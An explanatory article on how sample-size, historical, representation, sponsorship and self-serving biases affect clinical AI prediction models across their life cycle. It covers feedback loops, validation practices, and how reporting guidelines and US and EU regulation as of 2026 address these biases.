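A withheld test set prevents developers from tuning a model to the test. In a breast-screening competition whose results appeared in 2020, teams sent their software to the organizers, who ran it on mammograms the teams never saw. No single algorithm beat the radiologists. A withheld set becomes less reliable if developers can keep submitting, because the best of 20 submissions benefits from luck, as does the best of 20 models. Organizers therefore limit the number of attempts or keep a second set for the final ranking. They also have to choose the patients and the outcome, and hiding the test set does not correct a poor outcome label.

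In a neutral comparison, people who did not develop any of the competing methods test them all on the same data. Anne-Laure Boulesteix and co-workers argued for more such studies in 2013. A developer may spend far more time tuning a new model than tuning its rival, but a neutral team has no reason to favour either. Its members may still know one method better than the others. Researchers also usually get less credit for a fair ranking of old models than for a new one.

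White and colleagues recommend publishing a protocol before the analysis. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the result, so the researchers no longer need a high AUROC to get a paper. White and colleagues also want researchers to disclose how many models they fitted. Readers can then discount an AUROC of 0.81 if it was the best of 20 models.

The legal experiments suggest another remedy, which takes little effort. In one of them, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked some students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 for these students, compared with $21,800 for the others, and 4% of their pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. Developers could similarly list the most likely ways their result could be wrong, and then check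 them. However, the experiment was small, and a student who has held a role for an hour may find this easier than someone who has spent four years on a model.

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it, and repeating the test as patients, equipment and software change. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for the second Epic model because its performance varied so much between sites. In a survey published in 2025, 61% of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data.

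The first check is best done before staff can see the model's scores. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone has ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so it may help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Mass General Brigham avoided this by running the model for almost six months without showing staff its scores. Wong and colleagues tested it after staff had started to receive its alerts, though they found no clear change in the rate of sepsis.

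A hospital's own evaluators may also want a good result, particularly if they recommended the purchase, so someone else should choose the outcome and threshold. Another hospital's results can only partly replace a local evaluation. The health systems in both studies had adjusted the second Epic model to their own records, so patients in Michigan and Cleveland got scores from different models with the same name.

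## Which stages does each bias affect, and how do the five combine?

A bias often enters at one stage and causes harm several stages later, so a hospital that tests a model on its own patients may find that it works badly without finding out why. The table shows how the five biases affect the eight stages of a model's life cycle. "Enters" marks a stage where the bias can arise. "Harm" marks a stage where it distorts the model, a result or someone's care. "Detectable" marks the earliest stage where a careful person could find it.

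| Stage | Sample size | Historical | Representation | Sponsorship | Self-serving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of problem | Enters, detectable | Enters | Enters | Enters | |
| Data collection | Enters | Enters | Enters, detectable | | |
| Labelling | | Enters, detectable | | | Enters |
| Training | Harm | Harm | Harm | | Enters |
| Internal testing | Enters, harm | Harm | Harm | | Enters, harm |
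| External validation or trial | Enters, harm | Harm | Harm | Enters, detectable | Enters, detectable |
| Publication | | | | Enters, harm | Enters, harm |
| Use with monitoring | Harm | Enters, harm | Enters, harm | Harm | Harm |

Commercial interest appears in the top row because whoever pays decides which models exist to be studied. Locke, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Bias and Inequities in AI-Enabled Health Tools*, trace the tools that predict missed appointments to lost revenue, since clinics can't bill for missed visits. Some of these tools predicted accurately, so checking their accuracy would have revealed little wrong. The harm came from double-booking, and the patients most likely to be double-booked were often Black, Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native.

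A developer can detect that a sample will be too small before collecting any records, because Riley's criteria need only rough advance estimates. The entry for detecting historical bias applies only if the developer has a second measure to compare with the label, as Obermeyer's team had chronic conditions to compare with cost. Without one, the bias may stay hidden at every stage.

Representation bias can enter as late as the last stage, even if nobody changes the model. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston 30 years later. Sponsorship and self-serving bias are hard to detect early because outsiders usually have nothing to examine until a plan is registered or a model is finished. For example, one hospital system tested Epic's kidney-injury model and found that it performed worse than in the company's internal validation, according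 to Mass General Brigham's *AI tool moderately successful at predicting hospitalization related kidney injury*.

### Where published maps disagree

Other researchers have also sorted biases by stage, but they disagree on where each one belongs. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, list 29 sources of bias under five steps: nine under data collection, three under data preparation and annotation, six under model development, four under evaluation and seven under deployment. They put historical bias under model development, while Suresh and Guttag put it in data generation, which comes before any model is built. *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (2025) covers historical inequities under study design and dataset, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning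 research*, assign them to data collection.

The two classifications differ mostly in whether they place historical bias by its origin or by a decision it affects. Suresh and Guttag place it by its origin, which is unequal treatment in the past. Drukker and colleagues place it by its effect on the "prioritization of the relevant problems to pursue". If researchers have long neglected the diseases of one group, they will probably keep building models for other people. Drukker and colleagues may have put historical bias under model development simply because their five steps begin with data collection and include no separate step for choosing a problem. They also describe it as affecting all five steps, so the two classifications are closer than their headings suggest.

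Suresh and Guttag's placement is more useful to a developer repairing a model, because it implies that collecting more records from the same source won't fix the bias. Drukker's placement suits a funder or hospital deciding what to build next, when there is no dataset to examine. An auditor should probably ignore both placements and look for historical bias at every stage.

Sources also differ on where selective reporting belongs. Drukker and colleagues list "funding/publication bias" under deployment, while Cross and colleagues and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski treat publication as a separate stage. A separate stage seems better, because a developer who worked through Drukker and colleagues' list in order might not reach selective reporting until the results were published.

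Sample size bias does not fit these maps well. None of Drukker's 29 entries is simply a sample that is too small. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite a definition of bias as error that is not random and that a larger sample cannot reduce. Overfitting is an exception, because it causes a systematic error that shrinks as the sample grows.

### How one bias hides another

Internal testing is a poor way to find faults in the source of the training data, because the test patients come from the same source. Suresh and Guttag give an example from facial analysis. Commercial systems did much worse on dark-skinned women, who made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard test collections. At 4.4%, a system that got a third of these faces wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. The training data probably had the same gap, so the test collections did not reveal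 it.

Faulty labels are harder to expose than missing patients, because a larger or better-balanced test set doesn't help. Drukker and colleagues describe a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If the hospital admits members of one group less readily than their illness warrants, a model that reproduces this pattern will score well, because the same admission decisions supply the labels for both training and testing. A model that identified the patients the hospital should have admitted but didn't would score worse, because each would count as a false alarm. Where people label the data by hand, Drukker and colleagues recommend using different people for the test set, which addresses one labeller's habits but not those shared by the whole profession.

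Missed diagnoses can even make a model look better in the neglected group. Drukker and colleagues give the example of poorly equipped clinics where COVID-19 tests miss many infections, so only very sick patients get a diagnosis. Because severe disease is easier to see on a scan, a model that works equally well everywhere will appear more sensitive at these clinics. An evaluator comparing clinics could then conclude that the model favours patients at the poorly equipped ones.

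Leakage raises the score, which makes other faults easier to miss. Developers who merge several public image collections can cause it by including the same scan twice under different identifiers. Drukker and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein datasets".

All of this can be discovered, but only if someone wants to look. An evaluator who hopes for a good result and sees a high overall score has little reason to split the results by group, which takes work and may produce bad news. A subgroup failure can therefore go undetected without anyone concealing it.

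### One model with all five biases

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 patients, 2,500 at each of four hospitals. Group B makes up 10% of the patients and group A the rest. In each group, 10% of patients are ill, but doctors never recorded half of group B's cases.

| | Group A | Group B, recorded | Group B, unrecorded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 900 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
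| Found by the model | 720 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 10 (20%) | 760 (76%) |

Representation bias makes the model do worse on group B's recorded cases, because the training set included few patients from group B. Historical bias makes it do worst on the unrecorded cases, because the training records labelled similar patients as healthy.

The developer can see only the 950 recorded cases. The model found 750 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 79%, three points above its true sensitivity of 76%. Few people would worry about a gap that small, but in group B the measured sensitivity is 60% (30 of 50), 20 points above the true 40% (40 of 100).

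Sample size bias adds false confidence. With only 50 recorded cases in group B, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. It excludes the true figure because a confidence interval accounts for chance but not for missing diagnoses. Testing ten times as many patients would narrow the interval to about 56% to 64%, which would make people more confident in an estimate that is still 20 points too high.

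The ten unrecorded cases that the model correctly identified also appear as false alarms. If the developer improved the model until it found all 50 unrecorded cases, its measured sensitivity in group B would still be 60%, and it would appear to raise 40 more false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by their test scores would pick the worse one.

Now suppose the developer reports only the overall 79%, perhaps sincerely believing that 50 cases are too few to report separately. The sponsor then publishes only the results from the hospital where the model did best. Each hospital has about 238 recorded cases, and chance alone would put the best of four at about 82% on average. If most of group B's patients attend one or two of the hospitals, the best result will also tend to come from a hospital with few of them. A reader who obtained the data behind the published study might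 then find almost no patients from group B to check.

A hospital that buys the model because of the 82% figure overestimates the model's performance by six points for its patients as a whole and by 42 points for group B. Someone trying to uncover the overestimate would have to start with the bias that entered last. Results from all four hospitals would lower the figure to 79%, and a breakdown by group would show the 60%, but finding the 40% would require questioning the records themselves.

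From the start, the records showed the disease in 10% of group A and 5% of group B. Missed diagnoses in group B or a real difference between the groups could explain this gap equally well. To find out which, someone would have to test a random sample of the 950 patients in group B who have no diagnosis. In this example, about ten in a sample of 200 would be ill.

### How a model changes the records

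Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022) write in *The AI life cycle* that a model in use "becomes a creator of clinical data itself". They point to the care management algorithm that predicted cost. By giving Black patients fewer resources, it would have helped produce more records showing less money spent on their care. Developers could then train a later model on those records.

In the invented example, the effect depends on how doctors use the model. If they keep testing as before and also test everyone the model flags, they will find ten more of group B's cases each year, and the records will become slightly more accurate. If they save money by testing only the patients it flags, the new records will contain just the 760 cases the model found. The other 240 patients will go into the next training set as healthy people, and the model's measured sensitivity will rise to 100%, unless some of the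 missed patients return when they are sicker.

Most of the evidence on feedback comes from simulations, partly because hospital records seldom show whether staff acted on a prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated predictions that come true because doctors believe them. For example, a model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will die, so the doctors switch from treatment to palliative care and the patient dies. The team used the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, changed the model's false alarms to recorded deaths, and retrained it.

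As the model was repeatedly updated, it wrongly flagged a growing share of survivors. In one test, AUROC stayed level throughout because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A model trained on the oldest data and never updated had a higher AUROC than one updated every year with feedback, although yearly updating was clearly better without feedback. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the damage was much smaller when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

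An effective model can also distort the records used to retrain it, because the patients it helps to save are recorded as survivors. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this using data from 130,000 patients. In one simulation, the model's warnings saved 5% of the intensive care patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. After a single retraining, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%.

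That is a large fall for so few changed outcomes, and the deaths the model prevented may not be the main cause. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, and that 1% of those who would have lived would die as a result. If 10% of patients normally die, every 1,000 patients would include four or five prevented deaths and about four extra ones. The extra deaths probably distort the training more because they occur among people who looked well. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% without any effect from the model, 48% when its warnings saved 5% of the flagged patients who would otherwise have died, and 41% when they saved half. Saving ten times as many patients reduced specificity only modestly further, which fits this explanation.

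The published version of the study reported that a model lost 9% to 39% of its original specificity after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters (2023). It also found that using one model can spoil the data used to train another. When a hospital used a model to prevent kidney injury, some patients who would have died from the injury's effects survived, and a model later trained to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

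The feedback is more direct with models that write text. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on real clinical documents, including 216,307 radiology reports, and had them write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the AI-written documents, and repeated this for four generations. The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample, and the patients described became disproportionately middle-aged men. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports that sounded reassuring but missed serious disease, tripled to 40%.

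Rare conditions and some kinds of patient dropped out of the data, which amounts to representation bias created by the models. The test was extreme, because real hospital records still contain plenty of text written by people. Mixing real documents back in and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety, but adding more AI-written documents did not.

Feedback also makes monitoring unreliable. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which clinicians treated patients because of a model's alerts, and the treatment often worked. Each prevented outcome looked like a false alarm, so the measured AUROC fell sharply even though the model was predicting as well as ever. Adam's team found that AUROC can also stay level while a model gets worse.

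### What can a later correction undo?

Mistaken beliefs about a model are the easiest to correct, because an independent team can retest the model. But retesting cannot undo the treatment that patients received in the meantime or reveal what the sponsor found at the other three hospitals.

The effects of a small training sample are partly reversible. If the predictions are too extreme, a hospital with enough patients can rescale them to match the risks it observes. Rescaling doesn't improve how well the model ranks patients by risk; that requires retraining on more data.

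Developers can also add missing patients later, as Daneshjou's team did with skin images. But Suresh and Guttag warn that any correction to the sampling assumes the labels are correct. In the invented example, adding 9,000 people from group B to the training set would bring in 450 recorded cases and 450 ill people labelled as healthy.

Developers can correct historical bias in the labels only if the records contain the correct information in some other form. The care management team could replace cost with illness as the label because it had the same patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. If nobody ran the test, the hospital can only start testing more people and wait for better records.

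Adjusting a model cannot fix a poor choice of problem. For example, retraining a model that predicts missed appointments would only make it better at identifying patients to double-book.

Feedback is the hardest to undo because the altered records stay in the archive. Vaid's team tried marking the patients whose care the model had changed, and also removing them from the training data, but neither method fully restored specificity in the intensive care simulation. Both would also require a hospital to have logged which predictions its staff acted on. Adam's team had more success removing every patient the model had flagged, which worked almost as well as removing only the wrongly labelled ones. Their simulation was easier to repair because only flagged patients had false labels, whereas in Vaid's simulation some of the changed outcomes belonged to patients the model had rated as safe.

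Retraining on recent records can also create a cycle, which *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyzes mathematically. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk under ordinary care, and an alert leads to treatment that lowers it to 10%. A model retrained on the new records will predict 10% for similar patients. Doctors who trust that figure will stop giving the treatment, and the risk will return to 30%.

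*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients whose doctors did not use it. A hospital can get such data by withholding the scores for a randomly chosen group, but those patients miss any benefit of the model. The hospital also has to decide on this before release, because if doctors see a score for every patient from the first day, the only records of care without the model will be from before its release.

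## Do reporting standards and regulation catch these biases?

Few hospitals can test patients whom doctors never diagnosed, or withhold a model's scores from a random group, so most depend on what developers disclose and what regulators check. Researchers have written several standards for clinical AI, and governments have added laws. Almost all of them cover how developers built and tested a model, but not who tested it.

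### What the guidelines cover

A reporting guideline is a checklist of facts that a paper should contain. The main one for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which replaced a 2015 version. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists its 27 items. Authors should justify their sample size, describe how representative their data are, and report performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. They should also describe known health inequalities, explain why they chose the outcome, and state whether they assessed it the same way in every social group. Other items cover the funder's role, conflicts of interest, and where to find the protocol.

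TRIPOD+AI governs how authors describe a study, not how they conduct it. They can satisfy the items on protocols and registration by stating that they didn't prepare a protocol or register the study. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

A full description can still expose a bad model. A TRIPOD+AI report on the first Epic Sepsis Model would have shown that its inputs and labels depended on what clinicians had already done, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem before any hospital used the model.

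Two guidelines from 2020 cover trials: SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the final report. They extend general guidelines that already deal with funding, sample size and registration, adding items on the software's version, its errors and how unusable inputs were handled. In a trial of Google's eye-disease system, for example, the researchers would have to explain how they handled the photographs it rejected. GMJ News' *New STARD-AI Guideline Sets Global Standard for Reporting AI Diagnostic Studies* (2026) describes a similar checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

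STANDING Together, published in 2025, makes 29 recommendations about datasets, 18 for people who document them and 11 for people who use them. Those who document a dataset should record who is in it, who is missing, and any known sources of bias. Those who use it should check how a model performs in groups at risk of harm. The recommendations suit representation bias well, because a developer can see who is missing before training a model. They are less useful against historical bias, because people can document only the inequities they know about.

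*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) recommends 30 practices for building and running a model, most of them grouped under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Its experts disagreed over whether to recommend testing at several centres or at the hospital that will use the model. The Epic results suggest doing both.

### Rating one study with PROBAST+AI

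*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a finished study. It has 34 "signalling questions", 16 about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it evaluated the model. Both sets cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers use the answers about evaluation to rate each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The overall rating is the worst of the domain ratings, as Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*.

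In a small Chinese study from 2023, for example, Xu and co-workers built models to predict stress urinary incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or straining) in women who had given birth. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu's team used the records of 163 women from one hospital's pelvic floor clinic, training four kinds of model on 115 of them and testing the models on the other 48.

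The study does poorly on the participants domain. Of the 163 women, 104 (64%) had the condition, whereas figures that Zhong and colleagues cite imply that at most about 17% of women have it in the year after childbirth. A pelvic floor clinic attracts women with symptoms. The study also used a case–control design, in which researchers select people with and without a condition, so the 64% partly reflects that selection. A model trained on these women would probably overestimate the risk for most new mothers.

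The predictors were a measure of muscle strength and three measurements of the bladder and urethra. A reviewer has to ask whether staff took them without knowing who had incontinence, which seems unlikely in a clinic that women attend because of leaks. The measurements must also be available when doctors would use the model. If staff took them after the leaks began, the model detects existing incontinence instead of predicting it.

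Xu's team used an international society's standard criteria for the outcome, which counts in the study's favour. But the team didn't report the timing of follow-up, so a reviewer can't tell whether the interval between measurement and diagnosis was appropriate, and "unclear" is a reasonable rating.

The clearest faults are in the analysis. A test set of 48 would include only about 17 women without the condition, so the neural network's AUROC of 0.857 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.96, too wide to rank the four models. The logistic regression had a higher AUROC in the test set (0.876) than in the training set (0.815), probably by chance. The study has no calibration results and no stated method for handling missing data. One high-risk domain is enough to rate a whole study at high risk of bias, and Zhong and colleagues gave that rating to all seven studies in their review,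 including this one.

The rating would be the same if a maker of ultrasound machines had paid for the study, or if a team with no stake in the models had carried out the test, because none of the 34 questions concerns funding or whether the evaluators also built the model.

This is reasonable, because funding is not itself a flaw in a study's methods and the other questions often pick up the effects of self-interest. For example, another study in the same review, by Wang and co-workers, reported an AUROC of 0.995 in 242 test women, which is suspiciously high for a model based mostly on age, weight and details of the pregnancy. The team had balanced its data with artificial patients, a possible source of leakage, and PROBAST+AI includes a question about leakage.

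This defence does not catch bias that arises outside the paper. For example, a reviewer rating a published study cannot see the studies that were left unpublished. The Cochrane review of drug and device studies also found that standard assessments of bias did not explain why sponsored studies had more favourable results.

A model can be rated at low risk of bias even if only its developers have tested it. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Rhinosinusitis*, note that reviewers may change an overall rating from high to low risk if the dataset was large, internal validation was sound and the other domains raised little concern.

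PROBAST+AI could catch the problem with the care management algorithm that predicted cost, but perhaps only under "applicability", a separate judgement of whether the outcome matches the intended use. The outcome might pass the risk-of-bias assessment because insurers record cost in much the same way for everyone. Someone who reads only the risk-of-bias rating would then miss the problem.

### The law in late 2026

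In the United States, the FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends, but does not require, that companies show how well their data match the intended patients and report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Companies must tell the FDA about the financial interests of researchers who run their clinical studies, but hospitals don't normally see this information.

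Most AI devices reach the US market after the company shows that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. If nobody tested the older product by subgroup, the newer one may not be tested that way either. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, point out that neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Companies also don't have to publish the evidence they submit.

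From January 2025, a second US rule required vendors of certified health-record software to give users a standard set of facts about each predictive model they supplied with it. These included who funded the model's development, how representative the training data were, and who carried out any external test. No other rule described here deals so directly with both sponsorship and self-serving bias, although a vendor with no external test could comply by saying so. In December 2025 the government office responsible for the rule proposed removing these requirements as part of a plan to reduce the burden on software developers.

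A third rule applies the ban on discrimination in US health care to clinical algorithms. From May 2025, organizations that receive federal health funding had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking for race as an input would have missed the care management algorithm, which didn't use race. Enforcement is also doubtful, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and most bias in clinical models is unintentional.

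The European Union's AI Act goes further on data. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and try to correct them. AI medical devices are high-risk if they need approval from an outside body. The duties were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the duties would not apply directly.

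Article 10 addresses representation bias best. Its requirement that data be "free of errors" doesn't help with missed diagnoses that nobody recorded, because a developer cannot correct them. The article also sets no rules on who pays for a test or runs it. The outside bodies that approve devices in Europe mostly review the manufacturer's own evidence, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them.

### Do the instruments change what researchers do?

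Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial AI products for radiology. Of these studies, 392 gave some breakdown of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 (14% of all 545) reported both the number of patients and the product's performance by at least one of these characteristics, and eight did so for race or ethnicity.

Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup performance. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Company sponsorship made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.49 to 1.92), but that interval is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

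This is weak evidence against TRIPOD+AI in particular. Walston's search ended in November 2024, seven months after the guideline appeared, and most of the studies were older. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduced a scoring system for measuring adherence only in December 2025. But the figures do show that years of general calls to report subgroup results had little effect.

Walston and colleagues use a formula to show how much an overall figure can hide. If a subgroup makes up a share *x* of the patients with a disease and overall sensitivity is *S*, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

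1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

If overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of cases, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. In a group with 14% of the cases, sensitivity could be zero even if overall sensitivity were 86%. These are extremes, because they assume the product finds every case in everyone else. Walston and colleagues also use each group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group.

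Eye research has similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers papers published in highly cited journals from 2020 to 2023. Of these studies, 58.6% reported patients' sex or gender, and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry. Studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health reported race and ethnicity more often in 2021 than in the following two years.

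Trials' apparent adherence to the reporting guidelines depends on how it is measured. In 2022 Deborah Plana and co-workers examined 41 randomized trials of machine learning and found none that met every CONSORT-AI standard. In 38, the researchers did not assess poor-quality or missing inputs. In 2024 Alexander Martindale and co-workers examined 65 trials and found that the typical trial reported 90% of the required items. A trial that omitted one item in ten would fail Plana's test but score 90% on Martindale's. Many of the trials Plana examined also began before CONSORT-AI existed. Only three of the 52 journals in Martindale's study explicitly endorsed or required the guideline.

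Researchers seem to disclose what journals require. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera et al., 2025) examined nine papers from one cancer journal. All nine disclosed funding and possible conflicts of interest, which journals usually require before publication, but only two shared their data and the materials needed to reproduce the work. The sample is too small to generalize from, though the contrast fits the other evidence.

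Reviews that use PROBAST+AI have found few studies to trust.

| Review | Studies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues, incontinence after childbirth | 7 | All at high risk |
| Jennings and colleagues, cancer survival | 48 | All at high or unclear risk |
| Huang and colleagues, chronic sinus disease | 31 | 87% at high risk |

A rating that nearly every study receives doesn't help a hospital choose among models. It could mean that the research is poor or that the tool is too strict. The incontinence research is clearly poor, because none of the seven studies had external validation and six had no calibration results. All 48 cancer studies relied on one public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, so even a good result in one of them would be weak evidence about other patients.

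Some of the bad ratings may reflect missing information. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the 2019 version of PROBAST, partly because its reviewers expected that a full PROBAST+AI assessment of older studies would reflect underreporting more than demonstrated bias. Assessing bias is also slow, and reviewers have begun to use AI for it. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT helped produce preliminary judgements, which two people then checked.

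Regulation has produced little evidence from trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and posted results for 12. It also found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, but that must be a narrow count, since Walston and colleagues found published tests of 252 products in radiology alone. The trial count is more informative, although a search can miss trials that don't name the product.

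### Who shapes the rules?

In 2019 the FDA proposed a framework for AI that keeps learning after its release, and invited public comments. James Andrew Smith and co-workers at Oxford later checked the commenters' financial ties. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford team warns of industry influence on AI regulation* (2020), 63% had ties to companies in the sector, 9% definitely had none, and the team couldn't tell for the other 29%. The FDA did not require commenters to disclose such ties. Most of the comments (86%) cited no scientific literature.

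The study does not show that industry changed the policy, and Smith said the team had no good idea what effect industry had. Companies have the most direct interest in a proposal about their products, and they know things about the technology that regulators need to know. Academics were free to take part, but few did.

Most guideline authors are academics, and some work on several guidelines. Gary Collins co-wrote TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and FUTURE-AI, and also worked on the FDA comment study. This overlap makes the guidelines more consistent, but it also means that a small group of specialists decides what counts as good practice and often measures whether others follow it.

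The guidelines themselves have a representation problem. TRIPOD+AI surveyed experts about which items to include, and of the 200 who replied in the second round, 123 were in Europe, 56 in North America, 10 in Asia, 3 in South America and 1 in Africa. FUTURE-AI's 117 experts came from 50 countries, partly because its organizers later recruited 44 more people to broaden its geographic representation.

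### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

The argument for disclosure is that buyers and regulators need the information to act. A hospital with many Black patients could reject a scanner program that has no results for them, which would give vendors a reason to produce some. Disclosure also lets outsiders combine small studies. Walston and colleagues could not assess bias in radiology products because too few papers reported the necessary numbers.

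The case against reporting requirements is that authors spend time on long checklists while the models stay the same, and small hospitals have nobody to read the results. Some of the required numbers would also be nearly worthless. Walston estimates that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software probably had too few patients to compare men with women. Reporting separate results for men and women would satisfy a checklist but might persuade a reader that a chance difference was real.

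The argument that reporting is a burden is weaker for information that developers already have. A company knows who paid for its model and who tested it, and can write both down in minutes. Subgroup results take more work, but a developer who has recorded patients' sex and age only needs to rerun the analysis. The main expense is collecting data from enough patients to make the results precise, which a reporting checklist does not fund.

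Disclosure probably changes models only when somebody can refuse a bad one. Journals can reject a paper, the FDA can ask for more data, and a large hospital group can decline to buy. None of the adherence studies tested whether better reporting led to better models, so the benefit remains plausible but unproven. Even so, if the US removed its disclosure requirements for health-record software, hospitals would lose an easy way to find out who had tested a product.

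### What the rules leave out

The table shows how far each instrument covers the five biases. "Yes" means the instrument addresses the bias directly, and "partly" means it covers only some of the bias's causes or effects. The table omits FUTURE-AI because its advice is broad.

| Instrument | Sample size | Historical | Representation | Sponsorship | Self-serving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
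| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| PROBAST+AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| STANDING Together | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| FDA draft guidance and disclosure rules | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| US health-record software rule | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| US discrimination rule | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
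| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

These instruments offer the least protection against self-serving bias. None of them requires an independent evaluation, and a researcher with no financial interest may not see having built the model as a conflict to declare. The rules on sponsorship mostly reveal who paid, but don't stop a company from publishing only its best result.

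Historical bias is rated "partly" in most rows because developers can follow every instruction and still miss it. They can describe known inequalities and examine their labels, but no rule requires a hospital to test the patients its doctors overlooked.

None of the instruments covers the choice of which problem to work on. If nobody builds a model for a disease that mainly affects poor patients, there is no dataset to document, no paper to rate and no device to review.
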